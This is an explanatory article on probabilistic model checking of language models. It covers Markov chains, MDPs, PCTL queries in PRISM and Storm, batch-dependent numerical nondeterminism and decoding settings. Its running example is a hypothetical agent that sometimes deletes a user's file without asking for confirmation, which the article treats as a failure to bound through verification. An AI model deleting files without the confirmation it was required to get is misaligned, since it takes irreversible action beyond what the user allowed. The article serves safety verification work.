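# Probabilistic model checking of language models: how random outputs are modelled and what the results mean

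## What model checking computes for systems that behave randomly

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a precisely stated requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of situations with probabilities for moving between them, and writes the requirement as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. A program called a model checker then computes this probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since used it to analyse the Bluetooth protocol, airbags and heart pacemakers, and one group has applied it to the order in which people speak at the US Supreme Court.

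A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, also behaves randomly in ordinary use. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Under sampling, the same request can therefore lead to different answers, or to different actions if the model controls an agent (a program that can, for example, run commands or edit files).

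### States, moves and runs

The basic object is a transition system, which is a set of states and the allowed moves between them. A state records only what the modeller thinks matters about the situation. A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is a transition system in which each move has a known probability that depends only on the current state. The probabilities of the moves out of each state add up to 1. States also have labels, which are yes-or-no properties such as "delivered" or "harmful", and requirements refer to these labels.

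The lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Baier, Katoen and Parker, use a small chain that models sending a message. The system first moves from its start state to a state called "try". From there it delivers the message with probability 0.98 or loses it with probability 0.02, and after a loss it returns to "try". A run is one path through the chain, and the probability of a finite stretch of path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Delivery at the first try has probability 0.98, and delivery at the second has probability 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. These are the only ways to deliver the message within five steps, so the probability of doing so is 0.98 + 0.0196 = 0.9996.

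The theory treats complete runs as infinite, so a system that has finished stays in its last state for ever. A single infinite run often has probability zero, so the theory assigns probabilities to sets of runs. All runs that share the same finite beginning form one set, whose probability is the product of the transition probabilities along that beginning, multiplied by the probability of the initial state if the start is random. The probabilities of sets that do not overlap add up. For example, "the message arrives eventually" covers infinitely many beginnings, one for each possible number of losses, and its probability is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02² × 0.98 + … = 1. A run that loses the message for ever is possible in the chain but has probability zero.

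### An agent asked to delete a file

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a file, and the agent should never do so without asking for confirmation first. In a simple model the agent does one of three things. With probability 0.90 it asks for confirmation, with probability 0.08 it asks the user to clarify the request, after which it is back at the start, and with probability 0.02 it deletes the file without asking. The model stops at the confirmation request and at the deletion. In the input language of PRISM, one of the standard model checkers, it looks like this:

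```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 confirm, 2 clarify, 3 deleted
  [] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=2) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [] s=2 -> 1:(s'=0);
  [] s=1 | s=3 -> 1:true;
endmodule
label "confirm" = s=1;
label "deleted" = s=3;
```

How likely is the agent ever to delete the file without asking? It is tempting to answer 0.02, but that is the probability at a single visit to the start, and a run can visit the start more than once. Call the unknown probability x. From the start, the agent deletes the file at once with probability 0.02, or it goes through a clarification with probability 0.08 and then faces the same probability x again. The confirmation branch contributes nothing. So

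x = 0.02 + 0.08x,

which gives x = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.0217. This is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a state with a given label. A requirement that the agent delete the file without asking with probability at most 0.05 therefore holds in this model, and a requirement of at most 0.02 fails.

The gap between 0.02 and 0.0217 is small only because clarifications are rare. If the agent asked for clarification with probability 0.58 and for confirmation with probability 0.40, the chance of deletion at each visit would still be 0.02, but the overall probability would be 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.048. Loops like this are a good reason to do the calculation, because their cumulative effect can't be seen by looking at one step at a time.

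### Writing the requirement in PCTL

Such requirements are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994 by adding probabilities to an older logic called CTL. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, builds PCTL from two kinds of formula. A path formula describes what happens along a run. A state formula is true or false in a given state, and the central kind is true when the probability that a run starting there satisfies a given path formula is within a stated range.

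The most important path formula is "a until b", which means that the run reaches a state where b holds, and a holds in every state before that. The other two common operators can be defined from it. "Eventually b" (written F b) is the special case that places no condition on the earlier states. "Always a" means the run never reaches a state where a fails, so its probability is 1 minus the probability of eventually reaching such a state.

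In the file example, "eventually deleted" has probability 0.0217 and "always not deleted" has probability 0.9783. "Not deleted until confirm" is a stricter requirement but also has probability 0.9783. An agent that asks for clarification forever never deletes the file, so it satisfies the "always" formula, but it fails the "until" formula because it never asks for confirmation. The two probabilities are equal only because endless clarification has probability zero in this chain. If the model included a state in which the agent hangs, they would differ, and the engineer would have to decide which formula expresses the intended requirement.

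"Until" and "eventually" can also have a horizon, the largest number of steps the claim covers. The probability that the agent has deleted the file is 0.02 after one step, 0.0216 after three steps (enough for one clarification), and about 0.02173 after five. The claim that the agent deletes the file with probability at most 0.02 is therefore true with a horizon of one step but false without a horizon.

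Model checkers accept the question in two forms. According to the PRISM manual, `P=? [ F "error" ]` returns the probability of reaching an "error" state, whereas `P>0.5 [ F "error" ]` returns true or false. Only the second form is strictly a PCTL claim. The first is usually more useful to a reader, because "false" for an upper bound of 0.02 does not distinguish an agent with an error probability of 0.0217 from one with 0.9.

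### When the model contains choices

A Markov chain needs a probability for every possible next step, but often the modeller doesn't have one, for instance because a person chooses what happens next. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for this. Each state offers one or more actions, and once somebody or something has chosen an action, the next state follows at random with known probabilities. Verification researchers call the open choice nondeterminism. A policy, also called a scheduler, is a rule for making these choices, possibly at random and possibly depending on the whole run so far. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so every claim has a single probability again. The file example would become an MDP if, for instance, the modeller assigned no probabilities to the user's possible replies to a clarification.

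*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these ideas with a children's board game. The players roll a die and pick fruit from four trees, and they win if they collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die each name a fruit, and one moves the raven. The sixth shows a basket, which lets the players take any fruit they like, and this is the only choice in the game. The probability of winning depends on the players' policy for making that choice. The model checker can compute the highest probability over all policies, which is 0.6314. The average length of the game ranges from 20.88 to 22.34 rounds, depending on the policy.

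For safety claims, the worst case usually matters most. *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM manual, describes a probability claim about an MDP as a claim about the minimum or maximum probability over all ways of settling the choices. The probability of a failure is at most 0.05 under every policy exactly when the maximum is at most 0.05. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that security researchers use this by letting the open choices represent an attacker's moves. The bound then covers every attack the model can express, but not attacks that require actions missing from the model.

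The maximum probabilities for two requirements may come from different policies, so a single policy may not achieve both. In the board game, the policy that maximises the chance of winning has a 0.77 probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives, while a policy chosen for picking the cherries has a 0.91 probability of doing so.

### How PRISM and Storm find the number

Kwiatkowska and colleagues count PRISM and Storm among the mature general-purpose tools. PRISM dates from the early years of the field, and its input language has become a common format that Storm also reads. Storm is an open-source program about a decade old, and many researchers now run it from Python.

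The standard method that Katoen presents for computing a reachability probability in a Markov chain has two stages. The first stage uses only which moves are possible, not their exact probabilities, to find the states from which reaching the target is certain and those from which it is impossible. The second stage writes one linear equation for each remaining state and solves them together. The first stage is needed because the equations might otherwise have more than one solution. In the file example, the confirmation state leads only to itself, so its equation would be x = x, which any number satisfies. The first stage finds that this state can never lead to a deletion and sets its value to 0, and the remaining equations have exactly one solution.

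Tools can solve small systems of equations directly, but the work grows with the cube of the number of unsettled states, so for larger models they often approach the answer in steps. One such method, value iteration, starts with zero for each unsettled state and repeatedly substitutes the current values into the equations. On the file example, this reproduces the horizon figures above (0.02, 0.0216, 0.02173), which approach the true value from below. For an MDP, each equation also takes the maximum or minimum over the available actions, and these are called Bellman equations.

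Such a method has to stop at some point, so its result comes with a tolerance. Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶, and Volk and colleagues show that three algorithms agree on the board game to within a millionth. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. That error is within the tolerance, but it would make the false claim "at most 0.6" appear true. A true-or-false answer is therefore less reliable when the computed value is close to the bound.

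Size is the other practical limit, because each detail the model tracks multiplies the number of states. The full board game, with four trees of four fruit each, already has 22,469 states. Regular structure makes large models easier to handle. Storm can store the game's 44,954 transitions as a diagram of 946 nodes, and it can shrink the state space by 95% by merging states that behave alike. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers used this kind of compact storage to check Bluetooth models with more than 10¹⁰ states.

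### How this differs from testing

Another way to estimate the probability is to run the agent many times and count the deletions without confirmation. If the file model is exactly right and a tester runs the agent 100 times, the chance of seeing no such deletion is (1 − 0.0217)¹⁰⁰, or about 11%, even though the agent violates the "at most 0.02" requirement. Model checking has no sampling error of this kind, because it takes every path in the model into account, including the rare ones.

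PRISM's teaching slides quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing can only show the presence of errors, not their absence." Testing is even weaker for probabilistic requirements, since one observed deletion does not refute the claim that the probability of a deletion is at most 0.05. A tester can, however, estimate the probability and state how reliable the estimate is. Statistical model checking does this systematically, by simulating many runs of a model and reporting an approximate answer with a statistical guarantee. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, it works particularly well for Markov chains, where no choices are left open, and for claims with a finite horizon.

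Testing does have one great advantage. The tester can run the real agent, while the exhaustive calculation only ever sees the model.

### A theorem about the model

When a model checker reports 0.0217, that figure is correct, up to numerical precision, for a model with four states and given probabilities of moving between them. Further computation on the same model cannot show whether the actual agent deletes files at that rate. As described in the PRISM manual, someone constructs a precise mathematical model of the system, and the tool analyses the properties against that model.

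The probabilities on the arrows may be wrong, and even modest errors can change the result. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning then ranges from 0.4315 with the least favourable probabilities to 0.7961 with the most favourable. They note that this variation affects the outcome far more than the players' strategy does. In the file example, if the agent actually deletes without asking 5% of the time and asks for confirmation 87% of the time, the overall probability becomes 0.054 and the "at most 0.05" requirement fails.

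The states may also be wrong, which is harder to notice. In the model, the agent returns to the same start state after a clarification, so it behaves the second time as it did the first. A real agent would also have the user's answer as input. Suppose that answer makes it more confident, so that after a clarification it deletes the file half the time and asks for confirmation the other half. The probability of deletion without confirmation is then 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.06. All three of the original numbers are still correct for the first step, but the agent exceeds the verified bound of 0.05.

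Researchers in other fields have had to supply the missing argument from outside the model. Biologists often do not know the mechanism they are modelling, so their model is itself a hypothesis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of a growth-factor signalling pathway in cells, in which the researchers later compared the model checker's results with laboratory experiments.

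## Which variations in a language model's output are chances and which are open choices

The file model gives the agent a single set of probabilities, however the user words the request. A real agent's behaviour varies with the wording, what its tools return and how busy the server is, and people call all of this variation "nondeterministic". Verification researchers use the word only for open choices. A model checker finds the highest or lowest probability across these choices instead of averaging over them. An engineer who treats a chance as an open choice, or the reverse, gets a correct answer to a different question from the one they meant to ask.

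### Chance, choice and ignorance

In discussions of language models, "nondeterministic" can describe a random event with known probabilities, as when software draws the next token from probabilities that the model has just computed. It can also describe a choice with no probability attached, such as a user's decision to write three words or a careful paragraph. Or it can describe an event whose probability exists but is unknown, as when a search tool times out at a steady rate that nobody has measured.

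In *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*, Piribauer (2024) attributes nondeterminism to unknown operating environments, user interactions and concurrent processes, and probabilities to deliberate randomisation in an algorithm or to data such as component failure rates. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues add that a modeller can leave part of the system open because it is unknown or too complex to describe.

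A quantity that varies by chance is easy to confuse with a fixed quantity that nobody knows. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) gives the example of a drone of uncertain mass flying in gusty wind. The wind varies from flight to flight, so a probability distribution describes it well, but the mass has one fixed value. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue that if a car weighs somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg, assigning probabilities to the different weights has no logical justification without information about how likely they are. Weighing the car would remove this uncertainty, but more measurements of the wind would not stop it from varying.

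A cautious modeller can treat an unknown value as an open choice and consider every possible value, as *Probabilities Are Not Enough* does with the drone's mass. The resulting bound is safe, but a bad result has a different remedy when the value is fixed but unknown than when the choice is really open. More data narrows the range for a tool's time-out rate (and a model can represent that range directly, as an interval), but data about past users does not restrict what the next user types.

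People sometimes assign probabilities to things they are unsure about. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) borrows terms for two kinds of probability from a 1963 work by the statistician Francis Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann. Anyone can find the probabilities in a "roulette lottery" by experiment, while those in a "horse lottery" express somebody's beliefs. Both kinds look the same in a model checker's input file, and the output doesn't show which kind was used.

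### Sorting the sources of variation

| Source of variation | What determines it | Usual treatment | When the treatment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | A random draw from the model's computed probabilities | Chance | Greedy decoding removes the draw |
| Seed | The software or the user | Chance, if the software picks a new seed for each run | Open choice if somebody can select or retry seeds |
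| User wording | The user | Open choice | Chance, if good usage data exist |
| Tool results | Another program, a website or a file | Ignorance, if the tool fails at a steady but unmeasured rate | Open choice if an outsider can write the result |
| Adversary | Someone who wants the failure to happen | Open choice | Stays an open choice |
| Silent model update | The provider | Ignorance of which model is running | No longer a source within a run if the provider fixes the version |
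| Numerical differences | The other requests on the server | Ignorance of the server's load | Disappears if the arithmetic no longer depends on load |

The seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator. With the same seed and the same token probabilities, the software makes the same draws, so fixing the seed can turn a sampling model into a deterministic one. If a user can choose the seed, the draws are no longer chance from the verifier's point of view. In the original file model, each run has a 0.0217 probability of leading to a deletion without confirmation, but someone who tries 100 independent seeds has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that does.

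Tool results may need to be split into chances and open choices. A time-out with a measured rate is a chance event, but the text of a web page may come from an attacker who wrote it for the agent to read. Silent model updates may invalidate earlier results, and they also raise the question of whether the model version can change during a run. Badings and colleagues describe a multiple-environment MDP, which is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. This fits when one of several model versions handles a whole conversation and the user doesn't know which.

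### Why greedy decoding can still give different answers

The same request can often produce different text under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains how these differences start with rounding.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Then 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

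A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and each score depends on many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among its cores. If there are enough sums to keep every core busy, each core can compute whole sums. If there are too few, the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on the amount of work.

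A model's output can depend on other users' requests. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that with dynamic batching, the same request can share a batch with different requests each time. A busy server may run a larger batch, which may change the order of addition and so the last digits of the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, this can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers can diverge further.

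Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results, which is evidence against the popular explanation that outputs vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. However, multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but an individual user can't see or control the other requests.

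The effect on the text can be large. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The completions were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 going on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant code, which keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences, but it comes from one prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often completions differ in general.

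### How often it happens

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the top-ranked token at each of 32,640 positions when Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. Repeating the solo run produced no changes, so the batch was responsible. All 62 changes occurred where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

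Small rates of difference per token add up over a long answer. In a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of generated answers differed somewhere between the solo run and the batch of 32. Training the model to keep its two highest scores further apart reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The number format matters a great deal. In a separate comparison on one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changes with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few significant digits, 45 with the more precise float16 and none with 32-bit numbers. Tests can also miss the problem because of the batch size they happen to use. For one model, texts of 384 tokens showed no numerical differences in batches of 32, but in batches of 8 about 54% of positions did. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similarly irregular pattern for one prompt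 to the larger Qwen3-8B. Running 8 copies in a batch changed the answer from token 58 onwards, while running 32 or 128 copies gave the same answer as running the prompt alone.

Hardware also causes differences in output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues, covers the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. It found that accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which adds that batch-invariant code still depends on the type of GPU.

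These measurements concern greedy decoding, but sampling is also affected because the probabilities shift. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran ten questions through four models on four kinds of accelerator, with batches of 2 to 16 prompts and 50 runs per configuration. It recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

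The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends only on the gap between their scores. If rounding increases that gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. A shift of that size is realistic, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a standard deviation of 0.084 with bfloat16. If a single token decided whether the agent deletes the file, the same shift could raise the probability of deletion from 0.02 to about 0.022 and the overall result from 0.0217 to about 0.024.

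### Is server load a chance event?

Fu and colleagues describe the variation as random fluctuations, which could be modelled by adding a small random disturbance to every token probability in a Markov chain. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty argue for modelling it as a small set of possible calculations instead. For a fixed batch shape the result is always the same, and their batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics. Larger batches increased the variation in Fu and colleagues' study but made almost no difference to its typical size in the other. The latter result comes from a single small model, so the effect of batch size is still an open question.

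If batch conditions select among a few possible calculations, independent random disturbances at each token are the wrong model for verification, because two tokens generated under the same load share the same conditions. A provider that records its load could estimate how often each condition occurs. An outside user has no such record, so treating the batch conditions as an open choice is safer.

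The provider can also remove this source of variation, but the software then runs more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers in 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with its improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, builds on the same approach.

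### A terse request to delete a file

User wording can have a much larger effect than rounding. Suppose the agent behaves as before when the request is an ordinary one, but a terse request raises the chance that it deletes the file without asking from 0.02 to 0.10. The chance of a clarification stays at 0.08, so the chance that it asks for confirmation falls to 0.82. The user may word the request differently after a clarification. With no probabilities for the wording, the model becomes an MDP in which the user has two actions:

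```
mdp
module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 confirm, 2 clarify, 3 deleted
  [ordinary] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=2) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [terse]    s=0 -> 0.82:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=3);
  [] s=2 -> 1:(s'=0);
  [] s=1 | s=3 -> 1:true;
endmodule
label "deleted" = s=3;
```

A policy in this model is a rule for how the user writes. The agent's own behaviour is in the probabilities. The query `Pmax=? [ F "deleted" ]` asks for the highest probability of deletion over all such rules, and `Pmin=?` asks for the lowest. For the maximum, the equation at the start is

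x = max(0.02 + 0.08x, 0.10 + 0.08x).

The second expression is always larger, so x = 0.10 / 0.92, or about 0.109. The minimum uses the first expression, which gives 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.022, as before.

Users could also alternate between the two styles, or become terse only after a clarification annoys them, but the probability would still fall within this range. Forejt and colleagues use the fact that the highest and lowest reachability probabilities are always attained by policies that make the same choice whenever they are in the same state. Here there are only two such policies, "always ordinary" and "always terse".

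Now suppose that 10% of requests are terse. The average chance of deletion at each visit to the start is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028, and the overall probability is 0.028 / 0.92, or about 0.030. The requirement "at most 0.05" therefore holds under the assumed mix but fails in the worst case. The mix is a randomised policy, so its result must lie between the minimum and the maximum.

Piribauer proposes a score, from 0 to 1, for how much further apart the outcomes of two runs can be when the runs follow different policies rather than the same one. It suits quantities such as the processing time of a message. In the file example the score is 0, even though wording changes the probability of failure fivefold, because two runs are most likely to end differently when both users write tersely. For a rare failure, the minimum and maximum probabilities are more informative.

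### When an assumed mix is justified

The 10% needs its own evidence, ideally a log of requests to the same agent from the same kind of users, over a period long enough to show whether the share of terse requests is stable. A log from expert testers would be weak evidence about the public, and a log from before an interface change might be weak evidence about requests after it. Even a good log gives only an estimate, so the calculation should use a range.

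An engineer who doubts the figure can instead calculate the largest share of terse requests for which the requirement still holds. If their share is q, the overall probability is (0.02 + 0.08q) / 0.92, which stays at or below 0.05 as long as q is at most 0.325. The engineer can then claim that the requirement holds if no more than 32.5% of requests are terse, which is much easier to defend than a claim that relies on a share of exactly 10%. If the engineer can only justify an upper limit of 20%, the worst-case probability is about 0.039.

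The mix must also specify how terse requests are distributed among users. The example gives the same result whether every user is terse a tenth of the time or a tenth of users are always terse, but only because both styles lead to clarification equally often. If terse requests led to clarification with probability 0.40 and to confirmation with probability 0.50, the result would be about 0.032 under the first assumption and about 0.036 under the second.

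An average can also hide the higher risk that some users face. If one user in ten is always terse, the original model still gives an overall failure probability of 0.030, but the probability for each of those users is 0.109. An assumed mix is suitable if the requirement concerns the total number of failures across a service. It doesn't support a guarantee to every user, or account for an attacker who can learn which wording fails most often and use only that.

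### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

The worst case in the file example is realistic, because "always terse" is an ordinary way to write, so many engineers' objection that worst cases never occur in practice is weak here. The result also shows where to fix the agent. If the developer made it ask for confirmation after every terse request, the maximum would fall to 0.022 and the requirement would hold for every pattern of wording in the model, whatever the mix.

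The objection is stronger when the worst-case policy uses information that nobody has. Suppose the provider sends half of all conversations to version A of the agent and half to version B. Version A deletes without asking with probability 0.10 after a terse request and 0.02 after an ordinary one, and version B has these two probabilities swapped. Clarification still has probability 0.08 in every case. If the version is part of the state, the model checker finds a policy that writes tersely to A and ordinarily to B, with a failure probability of 0.109. Real users can't tell the versions apart, so whatever they write, the probability of deletion without asking averages 0.06 at each visit, which gives an overall failure probability of about 0.065.

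Security researchers met this problem long before language models. *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (2007) points out that a policy with access to every detail of a system can leak secrets that a realistic attacker could never see, and it restricts the analysis to policies with limited information. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) discusses a similar restriction for systems with several components, where each component decides using only what the others have communicated to it. Such restrictions can narrow the range between the minimum and the maximum but cannot widen it.

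Limiting what the policy can see also makes the calculation harder. According to Badings and colleagues, computing the best policy for a reachability requirement takes polynomial time in an ordinary MDP, but the general problem is undecidable when the policy sees only part of the state. The unrestricted maximum is still useful as an upper bound. If it meets the requirement, so does every realistic policy. If it doesn't, the engineer can check whether a real person could follow the policy that produced it.

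The modeller should check the set of actions just as carefully. If the model allows every possible request, it will include "delete it and don't ask me", and the maximum probability could then be close to 1. But a user who makes that request has already given permission, so the modeller should either leave such requests out or count them as confirmation.

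## Text generation as a Markov chain over token prefixes

Once an engineer has fixed the request, the model version, the decoding settings and the numerical conditions on the server, a language model's output varies only through the random draw of each token. The model computes the probabilities for these draws, so the engineer can use them to define an exact Markov chain for the text. The chain's size makes it difficult to work with.

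### The state is the whole text so far

Each state in the prefix chain is a prefix, which consists of the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The chain moves from a prefix s to the longer prefix sv with probability p(v | s), the probability the model gives to token v as the next token after s. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

The Markov property holds by construction because a language model computes the next-token probabilities from the text so far, and the state contains all of that text. The last token alone would not be enough. For example, an agent that has just written "look" may be much more likely to write "delete" next if it asked the user for permission ten tokens earlier. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, call such models "inherently non-Markov",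 whereas Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes generation as the simulation of a Markov chain. These descriptions are compatible because Boyd and colleagues are referring to single tokens, while Aboulalaâ's states are whole stretches of text.

Decoding software sometimes applies rules that depend on earlier text, such as a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. The prefix chain can represent these rules, but not rules that depend on information outside the prefix. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and those tokens are part of the prefix. If the provider hides them, the visible text alone is not a state of the chain.

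Every prefix longer than the prompt has exactly one predecessor, which is the same text without its last token. Two paths that separate therefore never meet again, so the graph is a tree. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) prove in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* that the probabilities of all complete outputs add up to 1 if there is a maximum length. The probabilities of a prefix's one-token extensions add up to the probability of the prefix, so a sum over the longest texts reduces to a sum over texts one token shorter, and so on back to the prompt. Without a maximum length, some of the probability could belong to texts that never end.

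### A two-step tree with three tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a program that checks PCTL claims about real models, and illustrates the full chain with three tokens and two steps. A tree of the same size can describe the file agent. Suppose the agent's whole vocabulary is "ask" (ask the user for confirmation), "look" (list the files) and "delete". The agent fails if it writes "delete" without first writing "ask".

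```
start
├── ask      0.7
│   ├── ask      0.1
│   ├── look     0.3
│   └── delete   0.6
├── look     0.2
│   ├── ask      0.5
│   ├── look     0.2
│   └── delete   0.3   failure
└── delete   0.1       failure
    ├── ask      0.1
    ├── look     0.8
    └── delete   0.1
```

The tree has 13 states: the start, three texts of one token and nine texts of two. Because each state contains the whole text so far, a label can express any yes-or-no property of that text, including the order in which two words appear.

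Backward induction computes the probability of failure from the longest texts back to the start. Each two-token text has the value 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a shorter text is the average of the values one token later, weighted by their probabilities:

value(s) = sum over all tokens v of p(v | s) × value(sv)

All texts that begin with "ask" have the value 0, so "ask" does too. All texts that begin with "delete" contain a failure, so "delete" has the value 1. The value of "look" is 0.3. The value at the start is therefore 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.16.

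Because the tree has no loops, one pass through it solves all the equations, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

### Each decoding setting defines a different chain

Most chat products don't sample directly from the probabilities the model computes. Temperature, a positive number T, makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

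The states of the full tree stay the same under all these settings, but the probabilities on the transitions change. The probability of failure in the example changes with them:

| Setting | First token: ask / look / delete | "delete" after "look" | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 0.700 / 0.200 / 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.160 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.907 / 0.074 / 0.019 | 0.237 | 0.036 |
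| Temperature 2 | 0.523 / 0.279 / 0.198 | 0.322 | 0.288 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.778 / 0.222 / 0 | 0.375 | 0.083 |
| Top-p with p = 0.85 | 0.778 / 0.222 / 0 | 0.300 | 0.067 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

A verified probability therefore holds for only one decoding setting. Gross and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 1, so their figures would not apply to a product that runs the same model at temperature 0.7.

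Lower temperatures are safer in the table because they make the most likely token even more likely, and here that token is harmless at every point that matters. This is not always the case. If "delete" were the most likely first token, greedy decoding would fail every time. Cutting off unlikely tokens can also raise the risk at a particular point. With k = 2, the software drops "look" as a second token after "look", which raises the probability of "delete" at that point from 0.3 to 0.375.

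The order of the operations also matters. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. After a temperature of 0.5 is applied, "ask" has a probability of 0.907 as the first token, so top-p at 0.85 removes every other token and the agent can't fail. If the software applied top-p first, "look" would remain possible as a first token and the probability of failure would be about 0.018.

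An engineer also cannot get the top-k result by taking the original tree, discarding the paths that use a dropped token and rescaling the rest. In the example, the surviving paths have a total probability of 0.79, of which 0.06 leads to failure. Rescaling gives 0.06 / 0.79, or about 0.076, but the correct figure is 0.083. Boyd and colleagues explain that rescaling at every step is not, in general, the same as conditioning on the whole sequence. The engineer therefore has to build the chain with the settings already applied.

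Changing the temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a positive one. Under plain sampling, every text of permitted length is therefore possible, including every harmful one. Any claim that the model will never write a certain sentence is then false, and only claims about how probable the sentence is can be worth checking. Top-k and top-p sampling do remove transitions, which makes some texts impossible.

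### The chain over a limited context window

A language model's context window limits how many tokens it can read at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2025) uses this limit to build a finite chain whose states are all texts of at most K tokens, where K is the size of the window. Until the window is full, each new token lengthens the text, as in the prefix tree. After that, the chain drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one.

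Until the window fills, the two chains give the same probabilities. After that, the window chain can return to a state it has visited before, because different long texts may end in the same K tokens. With a vocabulary of T tokens, it has T + T² + … + T^K states. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on strings of 0s and 1s with a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough to write out the whole table of transition probabilities. They estimate that the chain for GPT-3 has about 10^9632 non-zero transitions.

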